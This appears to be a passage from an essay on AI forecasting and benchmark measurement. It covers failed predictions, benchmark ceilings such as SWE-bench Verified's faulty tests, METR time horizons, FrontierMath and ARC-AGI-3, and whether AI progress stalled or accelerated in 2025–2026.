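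### Forecasts that failed in both directions

Predictions of rapid success have a poor record. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

Predictions that progress would stall have also failed. John Pierce of Bell Labs argued in *Whither Speech Recognition?* (1969) that recognisers would remain very limited unless they understood speech almost as well as a native speaker. Statistical methods later matched professional transcribers without anything like that understanding. The psychologist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 was released. His criticism that such systems are unreliable has held up better than the claim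 in his title.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is harder to score. By August its critics thought they had refuted it. One commenter in the thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that, at 80% reliability, GPT-5 could complete only tasks that take people 25 minutes, while the forecast reached four hours by the end of the year. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so the forecast was only a few months early. But the scenario also had AI by now completing tasks that take people months, and AI is well short of that.

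### False plateaus

Test scores can flatten while ability keeps rising. Suppose each improvement in a system doubles its odds of solving a typical problem. Its score then rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The gains shrink from 17 points to 3 only because the score can't exceed 100%.

Errors in a benchmark also lower the highest score a model can reach. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The best published score rose from about 75% in August 2025 to about 81% in November, and was still about 81% in February 2026, when OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that at least 59.4% of those problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

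That is 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A programmer who solved every problem correctly, but not in the particular way the faulty tests required, would score about 84%. The apparent plateau was therefore only three points below the highest score that good programming alone could guarantee. A much higher score would be suspect, because OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% by about August 2025, slightly above the 84% limit.

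METR's time-horizon suite runs out for a different reason. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it completes half the time. As Epoch AI describes the method, METR runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

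According to METR (2026), most of the tasks that determined the original horizons took people eight hours or less. If b is 0.7 (an illustrative value), a model with a 40-hour horizon completes 76% of eight-hour tasks, and one with an 80-hour horizon completes 83%. With few long tasks in the suite, METR could easily miss a doubling of the horizon. It warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and gave Claude Mythos Preview only a lower bound of 16 hours. If someone mistook that bound for a measurement, progress would appear to have stopped at 16 hours.

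Changing the task suite also changes the estimates. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the revised ones. METR notes that its new estimates generally fall within the uncertainty of the old ones. In March 2026 it corrected a modelling problem and lowered recent estimates by up to 20%.

Time horizons can also exaggerate progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

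### General systems in 2025 and 2026

None of the main measures of general ability shows a plateau in these two years.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's Capabilities Index | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Scores vary slightly between editions |
| METR's 50% horizon | 3 hours 34 minutes (GPT-5) | About a working week (GPT-6 Astra) | New suite with longer tasks |
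| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (best system, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 50 original problems, then 43 corrected ones |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 99.9% with a different harness |

Epoch AI's index compares models only with one another, so it can show that AI is improving but not that it has surpassed humans. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any scale can show even how fast AI is improving. He argues that benchmarks can rank two models, but a small gain in score might mean a small or an enormous gain in ability. If he is right, a straight line on the index is weak evidence of steady progress, just as a flat line would be weak evidence of a stall.

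METR's new suite extends the time-horizon record. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that horizons still double about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The essay *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. There is no sign of a slowdown yet. Horizons compare AI with people on work that people can finish, so they cannot measure what AI might do beyond that.

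FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that almost no one could solve. The best AI score on it in 2025 was 5%. Epoch corrected the problem set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The errors cannot explain this rise, because even if faulty answers had made 42% of Tier 4 unsolvable in 2025, correcting for them would have raised the best score only to about 9%. But mathematicians already had the answers to all the problems, so this test too cannot measure ability beyond that of the best humans.

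ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. People can solve all of them, so a perfect score would show only that AI had caught up with people. The ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the same day with two harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which the foundation treats as the fair comparison with other models, and 99.9% with a harness that had memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Much of what looked like a limit of the model was therefore due to the software around it.

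Very few measures of AI extend beyond human performance. Open mathematical problems and chess ratings do. Prediction loss does too, but it is less useful because language models overtook people at predicting the next token years ago, when the models were still poor at most work.

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the strongest evidence that progress has sped up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, but calls this estimate very uncertain. It found no major obstacle to another year of progress, but has little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers cannot check much of this.

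The acceleration may also be narrow. Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. METR's November study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore added tasks that require judgement, and AI did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

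Zvi Mowshowitz sees the same pattern in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he says the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants.

Naam goes further and calls the steep charts misleading about real work. He estimates that AI is 80% reliable only on research tasks that take a person up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and someone who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast.

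Naam also thinks that performance on real work is improving far more slowly than benchmark scores, but it is clearly improving. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their completion rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents. If they now give them harder ones, the figures understate the improvement.

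New tests with low scores add little to this dispute for now. The best model scores 12% on the professional tasks in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement. But a single score cannot show a trend, and METR's judgement tasks have the same limitation. AI could be stuck below human level at judgement or improving quickly from a low start, and nobody has repeated the tests for long enough to tell which.

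### Were any of the stalls at human level?

None of the five stalls held a general system at human level for years. The first four could not have, because general systems came near that level only in the 2020s. The fifth, the slowdown in pre-training, could have, but reasoning models kept overall ability from stalling.

On single tasks, such as chess and Go, programs passed the best humans and kept improving. Both games give a definite result that doesn't depend on human judgement. Progress came closest to a plateau at human level where people supplied the knowledge, as in expert systems, or the answers, as in speech tests. The successes in games are therefore a better guide to programming and mathematics than to history or management. The rate of progress also differs between fields, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found slower improvement in self-driving than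 in programming.

In most of the five cases, people ended the stall by finding a different method, which took them between two and ten years. Future stalls may end the same way. They might be shorter if AI could help search for a new method, or longer if people had to judge each new idea.

Any list of famous stalls also over-represents those that ended, so someone relying on it would underestimate how long a stall can last. Engineers have promised robots that do housework since the 1960s, and people still do it better.
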